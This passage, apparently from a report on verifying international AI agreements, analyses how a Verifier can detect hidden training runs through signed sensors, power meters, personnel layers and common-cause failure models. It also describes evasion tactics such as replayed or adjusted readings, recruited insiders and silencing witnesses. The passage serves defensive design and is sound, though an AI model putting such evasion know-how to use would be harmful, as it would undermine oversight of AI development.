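Separate wiring keeps the readings out of the management system, while signing makes changes detectable if the readings have to pass through it. The sensor should sign each reading together with a time and a running number. A replayed reading would then carry an old number, and a deleted one would leave a gap. The signature has to come from the sensor itself, because the management system could put a valid signature of its own on false readings.

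Signing a measurement doesn't make it accurate. If Langner is right about the pressure sensors, signing their miscalibrated readings would only have authenticated false values. A Prover might also move a probe to another cable or feed it an artificial current. The Verifier therefore still needs seals, cameras and independent calibration.

A one-way link can protect a sensor that sends its data over a network. The hardware lets readings out but carries nothing back, so an attacker can't use the link to reprogram the sensor. Langner considers such links worthwhile but insufficient, because Stuxnet reached isolated equipment on the laptops and USB sticks of contractors who had legitimate access. A one-way link also blocks remote repairs, so someone has to bring security updates to the sensor in person, and an attacker could reach the sensor through that person's computer.

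### Challenges and outside meters

Replay worked at Natanz partly because a healthy plant looks much the same from one minute to the next. A Verifier can make replay harder by asking for something unpredictable. It could pick a group of chips at random and have them switch a known job on and off in a random pattern over 20 short intervals. There are just over a million such patterns, so an old recording would almost certainly fail to match. The request goes to the chips rather than the sensors, so it also works with one-way links.

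The Verifier could also look for repeats in the raw data. Real sensors are noisy, so an exact repeat would be suspicious. In the valve attack, one waiting stage could last about two hours, according to McDonald and colleagues. That is long enough to play the same 21 seconds of data more than 340 times.

A more careful Prover could add fresh noise to the recording or calculate what the readings should be. Stuxnet itself carried built-in pressure values to use if it failed to record real ones. In the 100-megawatt example, the management system can subtract the same 20 megawatts from every real reading, which passes on every rise and fall that the challenge causes and requires no recording.

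For a harder challenge, the Verifier could send the chips that the Prover says are idle a fresh job that needs all of their capacity, then check both the answer and the time it took. A Prover that was secretly training on those chips would have to interrupt the training, use other chips or return the answer late. However, a short challenge would delay the training by only a few minutes, and frequent long ones would take computing time from honest users.

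The utility's meter operates independently of the chips, but its value depends on how closely the Verifier can predict the site's legitimate power use. Suppose that each chip uses 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling. If the Verifier tolerates a 5% discrepancy at a 100-megawatt site, about 3,300 chips could run undeclared work without raising an alarm, which is enough for a job of the size that Baker and colleagues want to detect. Reducing the tolerance to 1% lowers this to about 670 chips. A gap of 10%, like the one in the IAEA's uranium figures, would leave room for more than 6,600. Cooling systems use more power in hot weather, so a tight tolerance would also require good data on their consumption, and that data must not come only from the Prover.

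An outside meter also misses electricity generated on the site, so inspectors have to look for generators, fuel deliveries and unmetered cables. The utility may not be independent either. If the Prover is a government, it may own the utility or be able to order it to change its records. The Verifier could install its own signed meter on each incoming line, but it would have to protect those meters from that government.

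## People who can defeat several layers

Someone has to fit the meters, calibrate the sensors, check the seals and hold the keys. If the same person does these jobs for several layers, the Prover may need to recruit only that person to defeat them all. Such a recruit is an insider, someone with authorised access who secretly works for the other side.

Whistleblowing, interviews and much human intelligence depend instead on somebody on the Prover's side revealing a violation, on purpose or by accident. A reviewer therefore needs a list of the Verifier's staff and contractors who could corrupt more than one technical layer, and a separate list of the Prover's employees who would know about a violation.

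### Insiders on the Verifier's side

A contractor who installs both taps and power sensors could leave one cable untapped and clamp a probe to the wrong wire in one visit. An administrator of the trusted cluster could alter the program that compares the evidence with the declarations, which would affect every layer that sends its data to the cluster.

Suppose each administrator has an independent 1% chance of working for the Prover. If ten administrators have full rights over three layers, the chance that at least one of them works for the Prover and can defeat all three is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6%. If each layer has its own ten administrators instead, the Prover needs a recruit in every group, and the chance falls to 0.096³, or about 0.09%. Separation takes 30 people rather than 10, and giving all 30 full rights over all three layers would raise the chance to 26%. The benefit of separation is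 probably smaller in practice than in this calculation, because a government that can threaten one administrator's relatives may be able to do the same to others.

Even the best background checks do not solve the insider problem, according to Scott Sagan, a Stanford political scientist who studies nuclear security (Stanford News, 2017). He noted that foreign intelligence agencies had obtained classified information from insiders at Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore, two US nuclear weapons laboratories. In *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, Sagan and Matthew Bunn of Harvard warn that organisations with a carefully screened elite may come to believe that disloyalty happens only elsewhere. One of their examples is the security unit of Indira Gandhi, India's prime minister. The unit kept its Sikh bodyguards after she ordered a violent crackdown on Sikh separatists in 1984, and two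 of those bodyguards assassinated her that October.

### Sagan's argument about guards

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts urged the US Congress to put more guards at nuclear sites. Sagan's *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) warned that this could make the sites less secure. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* quotes the article at length.

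Sagan's main worry is that an extra component can bring a new way of destroying the others. In his jet engine example, he assumes that 40% of engine failures, such as fires, also knock out every other engine. Suppose each engine has a 1% chance of failing on a flight. A plane with one engine then loses all power on 1% of flights, a plane with two on 0.8%, and a plane with three on 1.2%. Adding guards carries a similar risk, because any new guard might be an insider who can defeat the others.

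Unlike engines, people also know they have backups, and they can take less care because they expect others to make up for it. Sagan calls this social shirking. An analyst who sees something odd in the tap logs may let it pass, assuming that the sensor team would have noticed a real violation.

Extra protection can also encourage people to take more risks. Sagan interprets the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 this way. Managers at Thiokol, the company that made the shuttle's booster rockets, first supported postponing the launch because cold weather might stop a rubber seal from working. They changed their minds when a NASA official reminded them that there was a second seal behind it, but the cold affected both. Other accounts put more weight on pressure to launch or on NASA's rules for accepting risk. Officials in an AI agreement might similarly permit larger training runs because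 six layers of verification seem to cover them.

Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, agreed with Sagan that guards are not like spare parts but objected that Sagan's numbers were assumptions. In Sagan's model of shirking, a lone guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. If the guards otherwise act independently, two are 84% effective together, but six are useless. Bunn instead multiplied everyone's effectiveness by 0.85 for each additional guard, which makes five guards about 92% effective together and six about 91%. There were no public data to show which model was closer to the truth, so Bunn suggested collecting some from the mock attacks that already test security at US nuclear sites.

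Bunn also argued that a larger force can cope better with a traitor. If five guards face three attackers and one guard changes sides, the defenders are in serious trouble, but one traitor among 20 guards makes little difference. This argument holds for armed fights but not for administrators, because one person with full rights over a trusted cluster can change its software no matter how many loyal colleagues they have, unless the system requires a colleague's consent.

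Other critics doubted that the comparison with engineering was useful. *Redundancy and nuclear security* (Apostolakis, 2004) argues that redundancy in Sagan's sense has little relevance to nuclear security, partly because one guard may be unable to do the whole job alone. Yellman thought Sagan had overemphasised the pitfalls of redundancy.

*How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) tested the argument with a computer simulation. In the simulation, adding guards did backfire because of insiders, and shirking made this worse. Risk-taking didn't cause a backfire by itself, but it left the system more vulnerable to insiders. However, the simulation used no real data on guards, and it held the organisation's capacity to supervise them constant while their number grew. The result is a reason for the Verifier to hire no faster than it can vet and supervise staff, rather than to keep the staff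 small.

### Separating staff and access rights

Giving each layer its own staff is the most direct remedy, but it takes a lot of people. Staffing one post around the clock takes about five full-time employees, so keeping two people on duty for each of three layers takes about 30 at one site. The Prover may object to so many outsiders near its secrets. Hurried recruitment also has drawbacks. Bunn cites evidence that after regulators ordered more security in response to the 2001 attacks, some US nuclear plants overworked their guards, lowered hiring standards and held down pay.

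Separate teams may still come from the same small profession. An academic told Baker and colleagues that the United States has perhaps 100 to 200 hardware security researchers, including graduate students. Only a handful of groups are very good at attacking hardware, and they know one another. The experts who vet the taps may therefore have trained with those who vet the chips. A reviewer should also check whether the teams share a manager or a vetting office.

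Under a two-person rule, nobody may open a sealed device or change its software alone. Such rules are routine in handling nuclear weapons, and Bunn notes that Russia's nuclear weapons guards use a three-person version. The rule fails if both people are corrupt, if a corrupt manager can give orders to both, or if one of them approves whatever the other does. Changing the pairs unpredictably makes collusion harder. Occasional test requests that the second person should refuse would show whether they are checking.

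Rotating staff gives the Prover less time to win over any one employee, and a newcomer may notice something that their predecessor concealed. But if staff rotate between layers, the layers no longer have separate staff. An engineer who spends two years each on taps, sensors and the trusted cluster will know the weaknesses of all three, and may still have working passwords for the first two. It is safer to move people between sites within one layer and cancel their old access on the day they leave.

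The Verifier can also bar any administrator from holding rights over two layers. This rule usually fails because of accounts that don't look like administrator accounts. Anyone who can reset passwords, restore backups or send out software updates for two layers can alter both. For every account, including those used by automated tools and AI agents, a reviewer should ask which machines its holder could change, directly or by taking over another account.

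### The workforce behind the personnel layers

Baker and colleagues argue for the personnel layers on the grounds that large AI projects involve so many people that somebody is likely to talk. They counted the names that developers published for three well-known models or model families.

| Model | Core contributors | All contributors |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 85 | 287 |
| Llama 3 (Meta) | 222 | 529 |
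| Gemini (Google DeepMind) | 712 | 1,254 |

The developers define "contributor" differently, and the GPT-4 figures omit staff at Microsoft, which supplied the computing power. The lists probably also leave out many people who could report some violations, such as data-centre builders and suppliers' employees.

Defeating a technical layer can create witnesses too. One interviewee with experience in hardware manufacturing told Baker and colleagues that many people in the company would normally know about a change to an existing chip's design, because it needs several approvals and leaves a paper trail. Dorschel and colleagues, by contrast, warned that one employee with access to the layout file could swap cells without anyone noticing. Both may be right, because the people who approve design changes would not learn of one made outside the approval process.

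The number of potential witnesses depends on the violation. A hidden data centre involves construction workers, maintenance staff, and suppliers of chips and power, as well as the AI researchers. A false declaration about a known job may involve only the researchers, the officials who ordered it, and whoever deceives the monitoring equipment. The personnel layers are therefore probably more useful against hidden data centres, where the technical layers are weakest.

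Contributor lists can also greatly overstate the number of witnesses, because someone can help to train a model without knowing that the declaration is false. Baker and colleagues accept that a Prover might restrict the violation to a small group that it has vetted and keeps under surveillance. If each person who knows about the violation has an independent 1% chance of revealing it, the chance that at least one does so is 94% with 287 people but only 18% with 20. Both figures assume that people decide separately, but a credible threat against all their families could silence everyone at once.

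The same loyalty affects all three personnel layers. Suppose that half of violations involve tight groups, and that whistleblowing, interviews and human intelligence each miss 90% of these and 10% of the rest. Each layer then misses 50% of violations overall. The product rule gives a 12.5% chance that all three miss a violation, but the actual chance is 36.5% because they tend to miss the same cases. A Prover who can always assemble a tight group escapes 73% of the time.

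Baker and colleagues propose several ways to make it harder for the Prover to keep its employees silent. The Prover would have to send relevant employees on regular visits to a building that the Verifier secures. Every visit would last the same length of time so that the Prover could not tell who had talked. Employees could also check declarations about their own work. An engineer who had spent March on a job missing from the declaration could report the discrepancy without knowing that it was part of a violation. Financial rewards and asylum could also encourage employees to come forward.

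These measures work better against secrecy within the workforce than against loyalty, and Baker and colleagues are unsure that the measures would overcome a determined effort by the Prover. The measures also create a shared dependency if one office handles both the interviews and the whistleblowers' reports, because a single mole there could expose the sources of both layers. The two layers should therefore have separate staff and records.

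### Biopreparat and the scientists who defected

The Soviet Union signed the treaty banning biological weapons in 1972, then violated it for nearly two decades. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy director for science, put the whole weapons programme's workforce at about 70,000, according to *Bioweapons from Russia* in Issues in Science and Technology. That is more than 200 times the number credited on GPT-4. Yet the full scale of the programme came out only after senior scientists defected in 1989 and 1992.

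*The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) reports that the government kept the programme secret by dividing information to an extreme degree and classifying the programme more highly than its nuclear weapons. The KGB also told scientists that the United States was still developing biological weapons, so the Soviet Union had to do the same. Military scientists did leak secrets to their Biopreparat colleagues, both at work and socially. But those colleagues were insiders too, so the leaks are weak evidence that anyone would tell a Verifier.

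Physical evidence had raised suspicions but not settled them. In 1979 anthrax broke out in Sverdlovsk, downwind of a military biological facility, and Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. Hoffman (2010), in *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990*, writes that Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of the institutes, defected to Britain in late October 1989, though Zilinskas gives March. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Pasechnik revealed that the programme was ten times larger than British or US intelligence had estimated.

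One well-placed witness thus gave Western governments evidence that years of intelligence work had not, but it didn't end the programme quickly. Hoffman's documents show that Soviet officials decided in December 1989 to keep the cover story about Sverdlovsk. Britain and the United States protested in May 1990, and that summer the Soviet foreign minister was still preparing to deny that his country had biological weapons. Western experts visited in January 1991 and left more suspicious. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in April 1992, about two and a half years after the defection. A large AI training run may take only months, so a Prover could finish it and use the model before anyone confirmed a whistleblower's report.

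The history of an earlier Soviet programme gives some support to interviews. According to Zilinskas, Western intelligence agencies knew very little about the programme between the world wars. After Germany invaded in 1941, German intelligence officers questioned prisoners of war who had worked in Soviet military facilities, and learned about several institutes. Some of the information was wrong, but much of it was worthwhile. However, the prisoners were beyond their government's reach, unlike employees who return to the Prover's office after an interview.

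The Biopreparat case may understate how well the personnel layers would work under an AI agreement. The 1972 treaty had no inspectors a scientist could safely report to, and Soviet citizens could not freely leave the country. But we know only about programmes that somebody eventually exposed, so the historical record probably overstates how often witnesses come forward.

### Automation and the number of witnesses

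AI systems that do the work of researchers could let a Prover carry out a violation with fewer people. The relevant number is the size of the smallest team that could do it in secret, not the total staff of an AI company. If a violation needs 50 people, each with an independent 1% chance of revealing it, the chance of exposure is 39%. If automation reduces the team to 25, the chance falls to 22%.

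Baker and colleagues observed in 2025 that AI models were increasingly capable of software engineering and AI research. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, some major technology companies claim that AI writes a substantial fraction of their code. That doesn't mean they employ fewer people, since their staff may take on more projects. But if AI systems keep improving at software engineering and research, a small, loyal team may be able to do what once took hundreds of contributors.

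Losing witnesses would be especially serious for rules on research. The same draft treaty would restrict work on AI algorithms as well as large training runs, and would rely partly on interviews and whistleblowers to check compliance with the research restrictions. A few people developing an algorithm may need too few chips for taps or power meters to detect their work.

Baker and colleagues expect some people to remain even if AI systems do all the engineering, including managers, data-centre workers and those who oversee the AI. They also suggest requiring these systems to refuse to help with violations and to report them. A Prover could remove this behaviour, but the people who removed it would be potential witnesses. There might be only one or two of them, and the Prover would choose them for their loyalty. Electricians and chip suppliers could still reveal a hidden data centre, but they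 would see nothing unusual if the Prover ran a forbidden job at a declared one.

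## Estimating how strongly layers fail together

A reviewer who finds that two layers share a foundry or a signing key still has to judge how much this matters. The shared element might account for one miss in 1,000 or one in three. Reliability engineers have models that turn such a judgement into the probability that both layers miss. The arithmetic is simple, but the inputs are harder to justify because AI verification has no failure record and a Prover would look for ways to make the layers fail.

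### The beta-factor model

Karl Fleming, a reliability engineer in the US nuclear industry, introduced the simplest of these models in the 1970s. In it, a fraction β of each layer's misses, called the beta factor, comes from causes that make all the layers miss together. The rest come from causes that affect only that layer.

Take three layers that each miss a violation with probability q. A shared cause occurs with probability βq, and then all three miss. Each layer also has a (1 − β)q chance of missing for reasons of its own, and these chances multiply as in the product rule. The chance that all three miss is therefore about

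$$P \approx \beta q + \big((1-\beta)q\big)^3$$

(The exact figure is very slightly lower, because the sum double-counts the rare case in which both happen.) If q and β are both 10%, the first term is 1% and the second is 0.07%, so the total is 1.07%. Independent layers would all miss only 0.1% of the time. The table gives the total for other beta factors, with q still at 10%.

| Beta factor | Chance that all three layers miss | Multiple of the figure for independent layers |
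|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10% | 1 |
| 1% | 0.20% | 2 |
| 5% | 0.59% | 6 |
| 10% | 1.07% | 11 |
| 30% | 3.03% | 30 |
| 100% | 10% | 100 |

The formula can be used to compare ways to spend money. With a beta factor of 10%, adding a fourth layer exposed to the same shared cause lowers the joint miss only from 1.07% to 1.01%, and adding more layers like it would never bring the joint miss below 1%. Halving the beta factor instead lowers the joint miss to 0.59%. Adding a fourth layer that the shared cause can't affect lowers it to 0.11%, even if that layer is no better than the others on its own.

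Good layers are more sensitive to shared causes than mediocre ones. A beta factor of 1% doubles the joint miss rate when each layer misses 10% of violations, but 0.01% is enough when each layer misses only 1%. After a designer has spent years perfecting each layer separately, nearly all the remaining risk may therefore come from what the layers share.

Suppose the Verifier learns that one of the three layers missed a real violation. Under this model, with a beta factor of 10%, it should put the chance that the other two layers also missed it at about 11%. If the layers were independent, that chance would be 1%.

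### Correlation and the worst case

For two layers, a correlation is often more convenient. Give each layer a score of 1 for a miss and 0 for a detection. The correlation ρ between the scores is 0 if the layers are independent and 1 if they always miss the same violations. By definition, it is the chance that both miss, minus q², divided by q(1 − q). Rearranging gives

$$P(\text{both miss}) = q^2 + \rho\, q(1-q)$$

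If each layer misses 10% of violations and the correlation between their misses is 0.3, both layers miss 3.7% of violations, compared with 1% under independence. The second layer then misses 37% of the violations that got past the first. When misses are rare, the correlation and the beta factor of two layers are nearly equal, so a reviewer can use whichever is easier to estimate. Both can be above zero even when the layers share no parts, if some violations are hard for every method to detect.

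Correlations between pairs of layers don't determine how often three layers fail together. Suppose that each of three layers misses 10% of violations and every pair has a correlation of 0.3, which means that both layers in any pair miss the same 3.7% of violations. All three layers might miss that same 3.7%, or each pair might miss a different 3.7%, leaving no violation that all three miss. A team that tests taps, sensors and attestation only in pairs can't tell which case it has.

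If the reviewer doesn't know how the layers' failures are related, the probability that every layer misses a violation can be as high as the best layer's miss probability. It can't be higher, because all the layers miss a violation only if the best one does. For layers that miss 10%, 20% and 40% of violations, the product rule gives 0.8%, while the upper bound is 10%. This bound requires no assumptions about how the layers fail, but the second and third layers don't lower it. Anyone who claims a lower figure because of those layers has to give a reason to think that they catch some of what the first one misses.

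### Causes that affect only some of the layers

In the beta-factor model, a shared cause defeats every layer, but many real causes defeat only some of them. A corrupt foundry, for example, might defeat attestation and the taps but not the whistleblower programme. Two other, more detailed models allow for this. *Procedures for Treating Common Cause Failures in Safety and Reliability Studies* (Mosleh, Fleming and colleagues, 1989) sets out the mathematics for nuclear analysts.

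The multiple Greek letter model adds a second parameter, γ. Here β is the fraction of a layer's misses that at least one other layer shares, and γ is the fraction of those shared misses that extend to a third layer. (A fourth layer would need another letter, δ.) For three layers with miss probability q, this gives three building blocks:

$$Q_1=(1-\beta)q \qquad Q_2=\tfrac{1}{2}\beta(1-\gamma)q \qquad Q_3=\beta\gamma q$$

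$Q_1$ is the chance that a given layer misses for its own reasons, $Q_2$ is the chance of a cause that defeats a given pair, and $Q_3$ is the chance of one that defeats all three. The half in $Q_2$ is there because each layer belongs to two pairs. All three layers miss with probability

$$P \approx Q_3 + 3Q_1Q_2 + 3Q_2^2 + Q_1^3$$

The terms correspond to one cause that defeats all three layers, a cause that defeats two layers plus a separate miss by the third, two causes that defeat overlapping pairs of layers, and three separate misses. If γ is 1, every shared cause defeats all three layers, and the formula reduces to the beta-factor model.

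The alpha-factor model contains the same information in a form that is easier to get from records. Each factor $\alpha_k$ is the fraction of failure events in which exactly k layers failed. Suppose a Verifier had records of 100 failure events in a three-layer system. One layer failed in 95 of them, two failed in 4, and all three failed in 1. The alpha factors would be 95%, 4% and 1%.

We can convert these into Greek letters by counting the failures of individual layers, which total 95 + 8 + 3 = 106. Eleven of them were shared, so β is about 10%. Three of those 11 came from the event that defeated all three layers, so γ is about 27%. If each layer misses 10% of violations, 0.46% of violations get past all three. The beta-factor model would give 1.1% from the same records because it treats the four pair events as if they had defeated all three layers.

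Any estimate of this kind depends mostly on the rarest events in the data. Without the single three-layer failure in the records, the estimated joint miss rate would have been 0.19% instead of 0.46%.

The effect of shared causes also depends on how the Verifier combines the alarms. The PDS method, a Norwegian approach to calculating the reliability of safety systems, multiplies the beta factor by a correction that depends on how many components have to work, according to SINTEF's *Use of the PDS Method for Railway Applications*. In the example above, a Verifier who acts on any single alarm misses 0.46% of violations, nearly five times the figure for independent layers. A Verifier who waits for two of the three layers to agree misses about 3.6%, compared with 2.8% if the layers were independent. The proportional increase is smaller under the two-alarm rule only because that rule misses far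 more violations even when the layers are independent.

In their usual form, all these models treat the components as interchangeable. That is reasonable for three identical pumps but not for a tap, a power sensor and a whistleblower programme, because each pair of these shares very different things. A reviewer should therefore put known shared elements, such as the trusted cluster, directly into the fault tree and use a beta factor only for causes that the map may have missed. Doing both for the same element would count it twice. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction for digital control systems in nuclear plants in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model, Component-Specific Priors*. When one digital failure disables several other systems, they would include that dependency explicitly in the plant model instead of using the usual hardware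 models.

### Nuclear failure records

The best public data on common-mode failure come from American nuclear power plants. Idaho National Laboratory maintains a database of these events for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). According to the NRC's guide to the database, laboratory staff search the failure reports that plants submit, pick out events with a shared cause and classify them. The published estimates use the latest 15 years of data, which the laboratory's *CCF Parameter Estimates* describes as recent enough to reflect current performance and long enough to provide sufficient data.

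Ma and colleagues give the example of electric pumps that fail to start. In groups of two pumps, both fail in 1.07% of failure events, which is equivalent to a beta factor of about 2%. Analysts without data for a particular component have often used a beta factor of 10% as a cautious first guess.

The averages combine rates that vary a lot by cause and component type. For the same pumps, both fail in 1.52% of events caused by a design, manufacturing or installation error, 1.94% of those caused by human error, and 3.47% of those caused by something in the environment, such as fire or debris. Before analysts add the data for a particular kind of failure, their starting estimates for valves are 20% to 100% higher than the general average, and those for pumps and generators are 40% to 70% lower.

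These differences fit the pattern in AI verification, where wear inside one device tends to affect only that device but a design error is in every copy. A reviewer would therefore expect a higher beta factor for flaws in a shared code library than for broken cables, but couldn't get the figure from the nuclear percentages.

Common-mode failures in US plants are also becoming rare. The database has 164 events from 1997 to 2001 but only 13 from 2017 to 2020. Complete failures fell from 25 to 2 between the same periods. Ma and colleagues warn that estimates will keep getting harder to make and that the field may need a new method. If an industry with decades of compulsory reporting is running short of data, an AI agreement is unlikely to have enough in its first few years.

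The nuclear figures also describe the wrong kind of group for estimating how often different layers fail together. According to NRC guidance, analysts apply them to components that are usually similar in purpose, manufacturer, maintenance or environment, as the 400 taps of one layer would be. Because taps and whistleblowers would not form such a group, accidents should disable both less often than they disable two identical pumps.

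Even within one layer, the figures may not transfer. The database records failures separately for each reactor unit, and Ma and colleagues report concern that applying the results across units would overstate dependence, because equipment at different units is likely to have less in common. Taps in two data centres might likewise fail together less often than taps in one, unless they receive the same software update. There is little data on digital systems to settle this. In fiscal year 2024 the NRC asked the laboratory to explore whether operating experience could support estimates for digital control systems, but the study was still unfinished in July 2026.

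### Scoring a beta factor from a checklist

Industries without a large database can estimate a beta factor from the design. IEC 61508, an international standard for the safety of electronic control systems, has a checklist of 37 questions for this purpose. *A Proposal for Enhancing IEC 61508 Methodology for the β-Factor Estimation* explains that the questions cover eight kinds of defence against common-mode failure, including physical separation, diversity, staff training and control of the environment. One question is whether the signal cables of different channels follow separate routes throughout.

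Each answer is worth points, and the total determines the beta factor. In the 2010 edition, the basic values for sensors range from 1% for the best scores to 10% for the worst. The values for the logic unit that processes their signals are half as large.

A checklist needs no failure record, which is a considerable advantage for AI verification. Two rival states could also fill in the same list separately and compare their answers. But the points reflect the judgement of the experts who wrote the standard and the technology of their time. According to Interoperable Europe's *IEC 61508-6:2010*, the method covers only hardware-related common-mode failures. A faulty code library would therefore be outside its scope.

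A list for verification layers would need other questions. These might include whether two layers share a packaging house, a source of random numbers for their keys, or an administrator who can reset passwords for both. The questions are fairly easy to write, but nobody has the data to decide how many points each answer should earn.

Adding up points is also a poor way to measure resistance to attack. Suppose a stack gets full marks on 36 questions and fails the one about administrators. Its high total may be a fair measure of its resistance to accidents, since most of the common causes are under control, but a Prover needs only the remaining one to defeat the stack. A checklist for AI verification should therefore include some questions on which a wrong answer fails the whole design, whatever the total.

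### When the Prover chooses the cause

The main objection to putting a beta factor on verification layers has two parts. First, the models above describe failures that happen by chance, but a state that wants to hide a violation chooses how to do it. Second, the nuclear estimates are based on how often failures happened in the past, and there are no past AI agreements to learn from.

The part about choice is easiest to see in how nuclear analysts combine causes. Ma and colleagues show that the overall alpha factor is an average of the factors for each cause, weighted by how often that cause has led to failures. A Prover isn't bound by those weights. If $P_a$ is the chance that all layers miss when the cause is $a$, and $w_a$ is how often that cause occurs, the two situations differ as follows:

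$$P_{\text{accident}} = \sum_a w_a P_a \qquad\qquad P_{\text{attack}} = \max_a P_a$$

For the pumps, the average is 1.07%, but a saboteur who could choose the cause would get 3.47%. The saboteur could get an even higher figure by inventing a cause that isn't in the records, as the people who wrote Stuxnet did.

Even the upper bound from the best layer can fail when the Prover chooses which kind of violation to commit. In the earlier example of three personnel layers, each layer missed half of all violations, so the bound was 50%, but a Prover who always used a tight, loyal group escaped 73% of the time. The bound is correct for any fixed mix of violations, but it isn't reliable when the Verifier measures the layers on one mix and the Prover uses another.

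Waiting wouldn't fully solve the lack of records. A plant's staff know when both pumps fail to start, but when every verification layer misses a violation, nobody has an event to record. The records would therefore include violations that one layer missed and another caught, but leave out most of those that every layer missed. In the example with 100 events, leaving out the only three-layer failure cut the estimated joint miss by more than half. Real records would have this bias every year, unless a defector or a later investigation revealed the missed violations.

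The objection is a good reason not to apply a 2% beta factor from nuclear pumps to a treaty between rival states. The formulas are still useful, because they only calculate what follows from a given degree of dependence. The Verifier still needs to estimate that degree, and can do so in several ways that don't require a failure record.

### Estimating without a failure record

**Conditional scenarios.** The reviewer can suppose that the Prover has compromised a shared element and calculate what the layers would still detect, without estimating how often that element fails. Nuclear regulators do something similar. When inspectors find a deficiency that could have affected every component in a group, the NRC adjusts the probability of common-mode failure to reflect it. According to NRC guidance, this often substantially changes how serious the deficiency looks.

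In a hypothetical design, attestation, taps and sensors each miss 10% of violations for separate reasons, and the trusted cluster checks the evidence from all three. The figures for the Prover's success are invented for illustration.

| What the Prover tries to compromise | Chance that the attempt succeeds | Chance that all layers miss if it succeeds | Overall chance of escape |
|---|---|---|---|
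| Nothing | – | – | 0.1% |
| The chips' signing key | 60% | 1% | 0.64% |
| The trusted cluster | 20% | 100% | 20% |

The Prover does best by attacking the cluster, although that attack is the most likely to fail. The reviewer should therefore report 20% for this design, or somewhat less if a failed attempt is likely to raise an alarm. The third column mostly follows from the design, so two states might agree on it even if they disagree about the second. They could then decide to protect the cluster without agreeing on how good the Prover's hackers are.

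The method covers only scenarios that someone has thought of. A small beta factor can represent the rest, as long as the reviewer says plainly that it is a guess.

**Expert elicitation.** Many experts could estimate how many violations the sensors would miss out of every 100 that the taps miss, but few could give a sensible correlation directly. If each layer misses 10% of violations, an answer of 37 corresponds to a correlation of 0.3. It is better to question the experts separately before they confer, and to ask each for a low figure, a high figure and their reasons. The reasons may be more useful than the numbers, since an expert who answers "70" has probably thought of an attack that belongs in the fault tree.

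When experts agree on an estimate, that is weaker evidence if their judgements are not independent. Hardware security is such a small field that five specialists might give similar answers because they have all overlooked the same attack. In an agreement between rivals, the Prover's engineers would know the most about its data centres but would have a reason to keep quiet about a weakness that several layers share. Each side should therefore publish its estimates separately, because an average would hide any disagreement.

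Reviewers may be able to defend only a range for the beta factor, not a single value. If that range is 1% to 30%, three layers that each miss 10% of violations have a joint miss rate between 0.2% and 3%. Whether that is precise enough depends on the decision. An agreement that can tolerate a 5% chance of a missed violation passes at both ends of the range. One that can tolerate only a 1% chance passes at the low end but fails at the high end, so the parties have to learn more or change the design.

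Working backwards can be easier. The beta factor has to be below about 9% for the joint miss rate to stay below 1%, so the designers only have to argue that shared causes account for fewer than one miss in eleven. Critics can then try to find a cause that makes this implausible. Arguing for a limit also discourages false precision, since nobody has to defend a figure such as 4.3%.

Always choosing the most pessimistic value can lead to bad decisions. The NRC document on grouping components warns that uncertainties can lead analysts to overestimate the potential for common-mode failure by enough to affect decisions. In AI verification, an inflated estimate might persuade the parties to drop a layer that would have caught a violation, or to abandon an agreement that was good enough.

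A Verifier can create its own data through joint attack trials, in which a hostile team attempts violations while all the layers are running and the Verifier records which layers miss each one. Suppose the team makes 200 attempts. The taps miss 20, the sensors miss 20, and both miss 8. If the layers failed independently, both would miss about 2, so 8 is a clear warning that they tend to fail together. The estimated correlation between their misses is 0.33.

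With 8 joint misses in 200 attempts, the true joint miss rate could still plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 8%. If each layer's 10% miss probability is correct, the correlation between the layers' misses could be as low as 0.1 or as high as 0.75. These data are enough to reject independence but not to tell a slight dependence from a severe one.

The team also needs to decide in advance what counts as failing together. A training run may last for months, so the layers don't have to fail at the same moment to miss it. But if the taps fail only in March and the sensors only in May, each layer could still detect the run while the other is down. Counting those two faults as a joint miss would exaggerate the dependence between the layers, while a trial that lasts only an hour might not reveal a fault that takes weeks to develop.

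Unlike a survey of accidents, a trial includes an opponent who looks for the weakest point, but its results reflect only that opponent and its budget. A state with its own chip factories might defeat two layers at once even if an academic team can't. Trial results are best read as a minimum for the joint miss probability and used alongside scenarios that the team lacked the means to attempt.

No published AI verification proposal appears to give a beta factor, a correlation or a joint miss probability for its layers. Baker and colleagues call their six layers "largely independent" without giving a number, which could mean a beta factor of 1% or, read generously, 20%. If three layers each miss 10% of violations, all three would miss the same violation 0.2% of the time with a beta factor of 1%, and 2% of the time with a beta factor of 20%. Published experiments mostly test one mechanism at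 a time, such as Kimpson's current probe. A single test rack with both a current probe and a network tap could provide a first joint estimate before any agreement is reached, by recording which of them missed each attempted violation.

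## Making layers different from one another

Designers can try to make layers fail for different reasons instead of adding more layers with the same weaknesses. They can do this by using different methods, teams or technologies, an approach engineers call design diversity. The best experimental evidence on it comes from software, because researchers can have many people write the same program and count how often the versions fail together. These experiments suggest that having people work separately isn't enough, because they still tend to find the same cases difficult.

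### Twenty-seven programs for one task

In N-version programming, several teams write a program from the same specification without consulting each other. A computer runs all the versions on every input and takes the majority answer. The idea dates from 1978, according to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), and expense was a major obstacle because N versions cost about N times as much as one.

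Advocates of the technique assumed that separately written programs would fail independently. In 1986, Knight and Leveson published a statistical test of this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. By then, Airbus was already using two separately written programs to control the slats and flaps of its A310.

Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 versions of a program for a simple anti-missile system. Each version had to read radar data, check 15 mostly geometric conditions and decide whether to launch an interceptor. The students could use any reference book but could not discuss the work with one another. A version entered the experiment once it had passed 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million inputs and compared the results with those of a trusted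 28th program.

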